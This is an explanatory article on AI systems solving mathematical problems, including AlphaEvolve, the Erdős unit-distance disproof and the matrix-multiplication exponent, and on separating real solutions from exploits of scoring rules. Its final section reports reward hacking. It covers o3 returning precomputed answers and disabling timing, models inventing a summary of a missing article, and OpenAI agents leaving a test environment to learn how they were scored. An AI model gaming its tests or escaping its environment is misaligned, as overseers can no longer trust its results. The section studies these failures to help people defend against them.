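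A month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Dumas and colleagues removed the first objection by turning all the complex coefficients in its scheme into ordinary fractions. They used the fact that *AB* equals (*AV*)(*V*⁻¹*B*) for any invertible matrix *V*, so inserting *V* and its inverse turns one multiplication scheme into another with the same number of multiplications. Their follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), gives a version with smaller rounding errors.

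The scheme still needs many additions. The first version without complex numbers used 315 additions and scalings (multiplications by fixed numbers). Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut this to 204, but the best version of Strassen's method for the same size needs only 156. If every operation takes the same time, their formulas imply that the new scheme overtakes Strassen's only for matrices with about 24 million rows. Both methods also have versions that first convert the matrices to a more convenient form. For those versions, the main terms of the formulas imply that the new scheme overtakes Strassen's at about 4,500 rows, but that figure leaves out the work of converting the matrices. Davis's doubt about the scheme's practical value is therefore better supported than the reason he gave for it.

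### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

A much simpler result had a clearer practical benefit. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are still free, nobody can use those processors. An early version of AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing machines and found this one:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

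Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Borg ranks the machine with the highest score first.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 cores and 40 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The rule selects the first machine, where the job uses the two resources evenly. On the second, the job would use half the free cores and leave most of the free memory unused.

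AlphaEvolve scored its candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and introduced it across Google's machines. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulated results, showing that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it cannot assign a job to a machine that can't run it. Google chose it over a reinforcement learning system because engineers can read and debug a short formula. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips.

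### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran the broadest test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, on 67 problems, some solved and some open. In most cases it rediscovered the best known solution, in several it found a better one, and in others it fell short. On an earlier set of more than 50 problems, reported by Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75%, beat it on about 20%, and did worse on the remaining 5% or so. Many of the known solutions are probably optimal, so a match could be the best possible outcome.

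Davis complained that the first announcement described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set a record, so readers could not tell what else the researchers had tried. The larger study also reports the failures, even on problems the researchers attempted only briefly.

Many of the improvements were small. One concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. The proved upper limit is 868. Davis thought the work on geometric symmetries behind an earlier record was more interesting and more likely to lead to further results.

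Georgiev and colleagues also compared a cheap language model with one that cost about 15 times as much per unit of text it read and 30 times as much per unit it wrote. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls to make the same progress, so it was still around 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. Many runs with the cheap model cost a few dollars and beat the published record. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones too, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

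The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to look for. They consider it probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new idea. It works best when a slightly better attempt earns a slightly better score. It looks for examples, so it cannot by itself prove that no better one exists. In some runs it exploited faults in the scoring rule.

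### From a pattern to a checked proof

One of the 67 problems shows how other AI systems can supply the missing proof. Arithmetic modulo a prime *p* has only *p* numbers, so a three-dimensional space built from them contains *p*³ points. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that includes a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be.

Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average relative size of its sets for many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one program built sets of size

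*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

With *p* = 13, the set contains 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms but a less precise remainder, so the new one refined it slightly.

The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and proved that the construction works. They compared the formula with the sizes of sets they had already computed. AlphaProof then turned the proof into a computer-checked version in Lean.

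The same method worked less smoothly in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, an advanced topic in number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. It also gave no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand. The construction was close to one in a published paper. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, although its language model's training data may have included the ideas.

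On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers simplified the construction by hand, added ideas from probability and found one that beat the previous record. Tao wrote a separate paper about the new construction.

### What people contributed

In all these cases, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems where AlphaEvolve first set records, and advised on how to present them. In the later study, setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

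A person can make the search much easier by choosing a better score. In one problem, the goal is to find how many identical cylinders can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it doesn't change when two cylinders move closer without touching. The researchers instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful.

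Advice in the prompt also mattered. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. In one experiment, they asked it for small Nikodym sets in a two-dimensional space with *q*² points, where *q* is a perfect square. Without a hint, it found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, without explaining how to build one. For *q* = 10,201, that is roughly 1,030,000 points instead of 94,000, ignoring constant factors. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of the larger number and eventually matched the target, though nobody would know the target in advance for a new problem.

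### Successors in 2026

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but other researchers have built open versions and changed the method. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) reduces the language model's job from writing a complete search program to writing three functions. One creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it by a chosen amount. A fixed routine alternates between disturbing and improving the arrangement, and keeps only changes that do not make the result worse.

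They tested it on packing hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The table gives the larger hexagon's side length.

| Method | 11 hexagons | 12 hexagons |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 3.9434 | 4.0000 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 | 3.9419 |
| Conventional optimisation software | 3.9249 | 3.9417 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 | 3.9416 |

Conventional software also beat AlphaEvolve here, so a record from a search guided by a language model does not show that the problem needed such a search. ImprovEvolve's program evolved on 11 hexagons but generalized well enough to set records for 12, 15 and 16 too. It set records for 14, 17 and 23 only after an expert edited the code. On a harder problem about functions, ImprovEvolve scored 0.951 on its own, below AlphaEvolve's 0.961. It reached 0.963 after a person adapted the program to start from AlphaEvolve's solution.

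*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, to place as many 1s as possible in a grid so that no three rows and three columns have 1s at all nine of their intersections. Each case cost $15 to $30. In an 11 by 21 grid, the search found a way to place 116 of them. Other mathematicians had already proved that no arrangement could have more, so 116 is the exact maximum. The search settled two other grid sizes in the same way.

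The search also produced arrangements for 41 sizes whose exact answers are unknown. These are weaker evidence, because Bhan and colleagues knew of no published values for it to improve on. It found a best possible arrangement for only four of seven sizes with known answers. Two of the seven programs that reached a best possible arrangement do little more than print a finished grid, so they contain no method a mathematician could apply to another size.

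## How have general-purpose models solved open mathematical problems?

Since the spring of 2026, general-purpose language models have settled open problems by writing complete proofs. A person gives the model a problem statement, and the model reasons in text and returns a proof. Experts or the proof checker Lean then determine whether the proof is correct. Unlike AlphaEvolve, this method does not depend on a scoring rule that rewards partial progress.

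### Points at distance one

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n*. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit can give more. In the original grid, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore gives about 8*n* pairs.

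The 16 neighbours come from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each pair gives four products, and multiplying each by 1, −1, *i* or −*i* makes 16. Each further prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours but requires a larger grid. The best grids have about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs for some constant *C*, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

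Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, and he later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to *n*<sup>4/3</sup>. Most experts expected somebody to prove the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had thought about the problem a little, admits that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He is one of nine mathematicians who checked and explained the solution in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

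In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The company had not built the model for mathematics, but had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model proved that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs.

The proof takes the idea behind the grid into larger number systems. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, it works roughly like this:

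1. Replace the Gaussian integers with a number system in which each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one.
2. Choose the system so that the prime 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors. Choosing between the factors, as with 5 and 13, now gives a number of choices that grows exponentially with *f*. From these choices, build numbers whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate.
3. Collect the numbers whose coordinates all have length at most *R*. If a number's coordinates are no longer than *R* − 1, adding one of the numbers from step 2 gives another number in the collection.
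4. Keep only one coordinate of each number. It is a single complex number, and therefore a point in the plane. Two points that differ by a number from step 2 are exactly one unit apart.

This produces at most *A*<sup>f</sup> points and at least *B*<sup>f</sup>/2 pairs, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f* and *B* is larger than *A*. As *f* grows, the number of pairs is at least about the number of points raised to the power log *B*/log *A*, which is greater than 1. The argument needs infinitely many suitable number systems that do not become too sparse as *f* grows. Number theorists already knew how to get them from a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

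The model's proof gave no value for δ, and the simplified version gives only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Will Sawin, another of the nine, raised it to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With 10<sup>100</sup> points, *n*<sup>0.014</sup> is about 25, so the bound guarantees only about 25*n* pairs, fewer than the roughly 32*n* from a grid scaled with the four primes 5, 13, 17 and 29. The bound guarantees more pairs than grids give only when *n* is vastly larger, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture, which was about growth as *n* increases without limit.

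### Why people had missed it

Sawin explains why a mathematician who tried this route could easily have given up. The natural generalisation is to pick one larger number system and let the set of points grow. He calculates that every choice of system gives the same growth as Erdős's grid, so the result gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. The model instead kept the primes and the size limit fixed and let the number system grow. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the systems grow, but considered it a frightening approach that often fails.

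Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked out the successful one methodically.

The answer and the source of the tools were unexpected, but the tools were not new. The nine mathematicians differ on how difficult this makes the achievement. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts, if asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one to try number systems of increasing size. He guesses that the full set is fairly short, and shorter than for Guth and Katz's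 proof about a related Erdős problem, which used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. Still, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

Nobody can test Wood's belief now that the experts have seen the answer, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But the model was not told which way to look, and Wood and Gowers agree that this hint would have made the task much easier for an expert.

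People chose the problem, and OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to improve the presentation of the proof. The original argument was correct but more complicated than necessary, because it used several primes where Sawin saw that one was enough.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Science News, for *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, that the company's model solved the problem in half of its repeated attempts, but OpenAI has not published the data or said how long the model worked. In November, a study in *PNAS* reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. Noga Alon mentions using GPT-5.5 Pro in his comments on the disproof, so it was already available in May, and its training data probably did not include the proof. As Wood points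 out, it is unknown how many other open problems OpenAI's model failed to solve, so the disproof does not show how often such a model succeeds.

### A wrong turn at the first move

A month earlier, an amateur had solved another of Erdős's problems with a model that anybody could pay to use. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no number divides another. The primes are one example, and {4, 6, 9} is another. Erdős gave each primitive set *A* a score:

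score(*A*) = Σ<sub>a in A</sub> 1/(*a* log *a*)

He conjectured that the primes have the highest score, about 1.64, and Jared Lichtman proved this in 2022. Under a second conjecture, from 1966, the highest possible score should fall to exactly 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman tried to prove this too but got stuck.

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, did not know the problem's history when he gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model produced the proof from a single prompt. A forum thread started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, includes a copy of the prompt. Price told the model not to search the internet, asked for a full proof or disproof, and added that the argument might need creative and novel elements. The model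 worked for 80 minutes.

The conjecture was true, as Erdős had thought, so the surprise was the method and how easy the problem turned out to be. Earlier researchers had all started by restating the question in terms of probability, according to Nature. The model left the question in its original form and used a formula well known in neighbouring areas. Terence Tao told Scientific American that the people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

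Price chose the problem and wrote the prompt, then sent the model's answer to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate who recognised that it might be important and alerted experts. The raw proof was poorly written, and Lichtman says an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that the proof has passed a check in Lean.

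### A counterexample that fits in a few lines

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn a list of *n* numbers into another list of *n* numbers, using only addition and multiplication. An example is *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*, *y* + *x*²), which is undone by (*x*, *y* − *x*²). A function's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the function stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the function can be undone within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then a single formula of the same kind undoes the whole function.

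In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a function of three variables that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and others did so in Lean. Adding variables that the function leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The counterexample does not settle the case of two variables.

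Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the function. The published accounts do not describe in more detail who did what.

The counterexample is surprisingly small for a conjecture that stood for decades. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of code that checks it. Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that checking it is very quick but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Nobody has a full explanation of why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they cannot explain the coefficients.

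### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme did not lower the best known exponent for matrix multiplication, which stayed at about 2.37. The lowest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. It cannot be below 2, because the product of two *n* by *n* matrices has *n*² entries. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) recalls that many computer scientists were extremely confident that ω was exactly 2. He doubted it, but thought that proving ω was greater than 2 would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

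An internal OpenAI model proved that ω is 9/4, or 2.25. In October 2026, the company released methods with exponents arbitrarily close to this value, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

The second proof uses a task that seems to have nothing to do with matrices, checking whether a list contains any repeated items. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the argument:

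1. Take a network that checks a list by sorting it and comparing neighbouring items.
2. Suppose that ω were below 9/4. The faster multiplication would then supply identities for compressing many such networks, each checking its own list, into one.
3. The compressed network would be smaller than the smallest size that can do the job, which the paper establishes separately.
4. This is a contradiction, so ω cannot be below 9/4.

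The paper also gives a minimum of *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions for any method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, not counting additions. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 3 million, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method. No practical method comes close to this minimum, and the paper does not provide one. The Lean proof covers the exponent for methods that do not use division, so the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's rival claim that the exponent is 2 cannot be right for those methods.

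### The result nobody had announced

Finding the minimum size of the list-checking network turned out to be a major discovery itself. Computer scientists describe a chip's work as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND and OR. They believe many problems require enormous circuits, but for general circuits they had only been able to prove minimum sizes proportional to the length of the input. Ryan Williams of MIT says this type of problem has been a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

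Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that OpenAI's paper broke through this barrier. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a circuit that checks a list of *n* bits for repeats needs at least about *n*(log *n*)<sup>a</sup> gates, for some constant *a* above 0. OpenAI used this limit as a step in the argument about matrices, without presenting it as a discovery. Zamir thinks the limit may matter more than the exponent itself, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). He found the paper long, confusing and badly written, and does not know whether anybody at OpenAI read it before publishing it.

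OpenAI proved a minimum size for a special kind of network in Lean, but argued only in prose that the limit extends to ordinary circuits. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied that step in Lean. The audit rebuilt the existing proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs. It then proved that any circuit with *s* gates and *n* input bits can be turned into such a network with at most *n* + 3*s* + 2 nodes. A circuit much smaller than the limit would give a network that is too small, so the limit applies to ordinary circuits as well.

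The audit states the limit for a list of 2<sup>w</sup> items with 2*w* bits each, or *N* bits in total. For large enough *w*, every circuit that checks the list needs more than

*N*(*w*<sup>η</sup> − 3)/4

gates, where η is a constant above 0. Since *w* is close to the logarithm of *N*, this grows faster than any fixed multiple of *N*. The proof shows that η exists without giving its value, and a small η would make the growth extremely slow. If η were 0.1, for instance, *w* would have to pass 282 million before the limit exceeded *N*. The importance of the result lies in breaking the barrier at all, as it says almost nothing about circuits that anyone could build.

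### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem solved so far is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. A smooth formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis limits this error to roughly the square root of the upper limit, which here is 1,000. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it in November 2026, and Lean's community certified the proof. Most mathematicians had expected the hypothesis to be true, so the surprise was how soon it was proved. People contributed more here than in the primitive-sets case. Alpöge guided the approach, though *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

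*OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, almost all from one agent given one prompt. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company followed them later that month with a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had widely assumed this hypothesis when arguing that certain problems have no fast solution.

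### Solved or merely found?

GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that were listed as open on a website run by Thomas Bloom. Bloom had listed them as open because he did not know of the solutions. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved the problems. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as TokenFeed recounts. Finding the solutions was useful, but it was no evidence that GPT-5 could solve an open problem.

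Lean would not have prevented this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. Lean does catch other errors. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers in October 2026 over a wrong sign.

Checking originality still depends on specialists who know the literature. For the unit distance problem, Alon and colleagues traced the main steps of the proof to earlier work. One step resembles an argument that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007, and papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna already contained stronger versions of the number systems the proof required. Alon and colleagues found no earlier use of these ideas to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI published a shortened record of the model's reasoning, which lets readers see where some ideas came from. Telling a model not to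 search the internet, as Price did, is a weaker safeguard because the model may still reproduce ideas from a paper in its training data.

Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite this earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author who left out such references had come up with the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model, which has probably processed the papers in training. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, asks whether mathematicians who put their work online for free intended AI companies to build headline results on it.

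The people involved have no settled way to share credit yet either. Bloom writes in *Erdős Problem #1196* that the paper that followed Price's discovery has eight authors, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao. Independent discovery has also become harder to recognise. Scientific American describes two groups that used the same model on the same question in quantum cryptography and obtained proofs almost simultaneously. In another post, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger limit.

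## How can a real solution be told from an exploit of the scoring rule?

The proof checker Lean can confirm a mathematical proof, but no such checker exists for a robot's gait or an aircraft brake. Researchers usually start with only a score, and both valid solutions and exploits can score highly.

### Why more search finds more exploits

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 hits a flaw in the scoring rule, and that the flaw gives it a higher score than any honest attempt can reach. If the candidates are independent, the chance that *n* of them include at least one exploit is

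1 − (1 − 1/1,000)<sup>n</sup>

If each candidate independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, the chance that a search includes at least one is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The search returns the candidate with the highest score, so a single exploit is enough to spoil the result if it outscores the real solutions. A laboratory could test its rule on 100 candidates, see nothing wrong, and still get an exploit almost every time it ran the full search of 10,000.

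In a real search, candidates are not independent. An evolutionary algorithm copies whatever scores well, so a single exploit can soon fill the population. But a search may never reach a flaw in the scoring rule if no series of small improvements leads to it.

Selection also favours errors when the scoring rule has no outright flaw. Suppose a score is the sum of a candidate's true quality and a random measurement error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 points above the mean and the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 points above it, but half of each margin is measurement error. The longer search still finds a better candidate, although the score overstates that candidate's quality by more. In the first example, by contrast, the longer search gives a worse result because an exploit replaces the real solution.

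Both examples illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that replaced a real solution with an exploit. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One attempt was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the tests visible to the search and 43% of a hidden set. Another, which the search chose, was a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

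SpecBench has 30 programming tasks. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. More search did not reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates, and the largest gaps often grew. More capable models, however, had smaller gaps.

Zhao and colleagues measure exploits by the gap between visible and hidden test scores, but deliberate exploits were rare, and the gap also includes failures that involve no exploit. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 percentage points. In a more typical case, a database program passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but not together.

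### Exploits in evolved creatures and programs

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, gaining speed from their height. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed the rule by giving each creature time to collapse before the scoring began.

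Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, but his first scoring rule and its replacement were both exploited. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower. He then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well. They were very tall, with a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

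GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs, was given a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave it and the rest of the population perfect scores.

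Other exploits used faults in a simulator or a game. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated that there was no strain on the aircraft or pilot.

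In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found a way to complete the first level without the game moving on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the player kept gaining points while moving around. This raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million, although the game's own counter stops at 99,999. The game's original developers had not known about the bug.

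### Faulty evaluators in AlphaEvolve runs

AlphaEvolve exploited mathematical scoring rules in much the same way. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked it to find a function that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to one unit. The score was the smallest of these overlaps, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411. But the scoring program only estimated the areas, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score because the estimates were badly wrong.

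This was the first problem the researchers tried. They would now allow only step functions with fixed-width steps, whose areas a computer can calculate exactly. With that restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several related problems.

A second kind of fault arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the program checks it only at certain points. A function that should never be negative can dip below zero between those points. The search for gravitational-wave detectors had the same problem when it tested too few frequencies. Some AlphaEvolve runs also relied on answers from cheap language models, and the search exploited their mistakes.

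### How often language models exploit their tests

Researchers who study language models usually call an exploit reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports its tests of OpenAI's model o3. The model exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One reason for the difference may be that o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench.

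In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed to time it properly, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a similar problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to speed up such programs. The company had announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. After outside programmers questioned the results, it acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

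Unlike Sims's creatures, which had no information about what he wanted, o3 could often tell that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week project in which o3 exploited the scoring in ten of ten runs, but in only three of ten after an instruction that gave more context. The runs were few, however, and another language model judged them.

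Later studies compared more models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with possible shortcuts, such as reading a file that happened to contain the answer. The rate at which models took shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted about 180 tasks, counting each step of linked tasks separately, so a model with a result of 0% could have a true rate of about 1%. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same original training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%.

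Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in four pairs of models, where reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning raised the exploit rate by 32% to 170%. Some of their eight settings did not involve programming. In one of these, models had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and had information that the scoring program checked only the format. Some models invented a summary of the missing article. Longer reasoning raised the overall exploit rate slightly, but lowered it in at least one setting for every model.

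In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that newer coding models tried to cheat mostly on the hardest problems and rarely on easy ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment, apparently to find out how the test was scored, according to a later METR investigation.

These rates suggest that exploits become more common as real solutions become harder to find, so researchers who keep setting harder tasks can expect to see more of them. The rates do not show whether models have become more or less prone to exploits, because each study used different tasks and counted different behaviour.

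### Seven checks

No single check catches every exploit, so researchers combine several:

1. Test every case, or calculate exactly. This catches failures on rare inputs and scores that depend on rounding. For one AlphaEvolve problem, Georgiev and colleagues used both a fast scoring program that rounded numbers and a slower one that worked with exact fractions. Exhaustive testing cannot correct a mistaken rule, however. The program that returned an empty list would have passed the sorting test for every possible input.
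2. Change the conditions. This catches solutions that depend on an accident of the test, as Thompson's circuit partly did. In another experiment, Ellefsen and colleagues evolved simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous. The best ones ignored the food. Edible and poisonous items always alternated, so they only had to alternate between eating and not eating. Shuffling the items solved the problem.
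3. Use fresh data. This catches memorised answers, such as the compiler's table. The new data must not share the old flaw, though: new foods in the same alternating order would not have exposed Ellefsen's animals. Hidden tests also lose their value once researchers use them to choose between candidates.
4. Build the device. This catches errors in a simulator. A real brake with Feldt's evolved software would have shown at once that the force was enormous. Building is expensive, and a single working copy does not show that the next one will work.
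5. Prove the result. This catches patterns that hold only in the cases somebody has computed. A proof can also turn an approximate answer into an exact one. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres around a central one still had overlaps, but they were so tiny that a mathematical argument could show that an exact arrangement exists.
6. Inspect the solution. This catches violations of knowledge that nobody wrote into the rule. Krcah understood his tenfold improvement only when he watched the creatures move. In a search for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions, the results scored very well, but an expert saw at once that they were chaotic piles no geologist would accept.
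7. Repair the rule and run the search again. If the old solution depended on the flaw, its score will fall. The new search may then find a valid solution, or another exploit.

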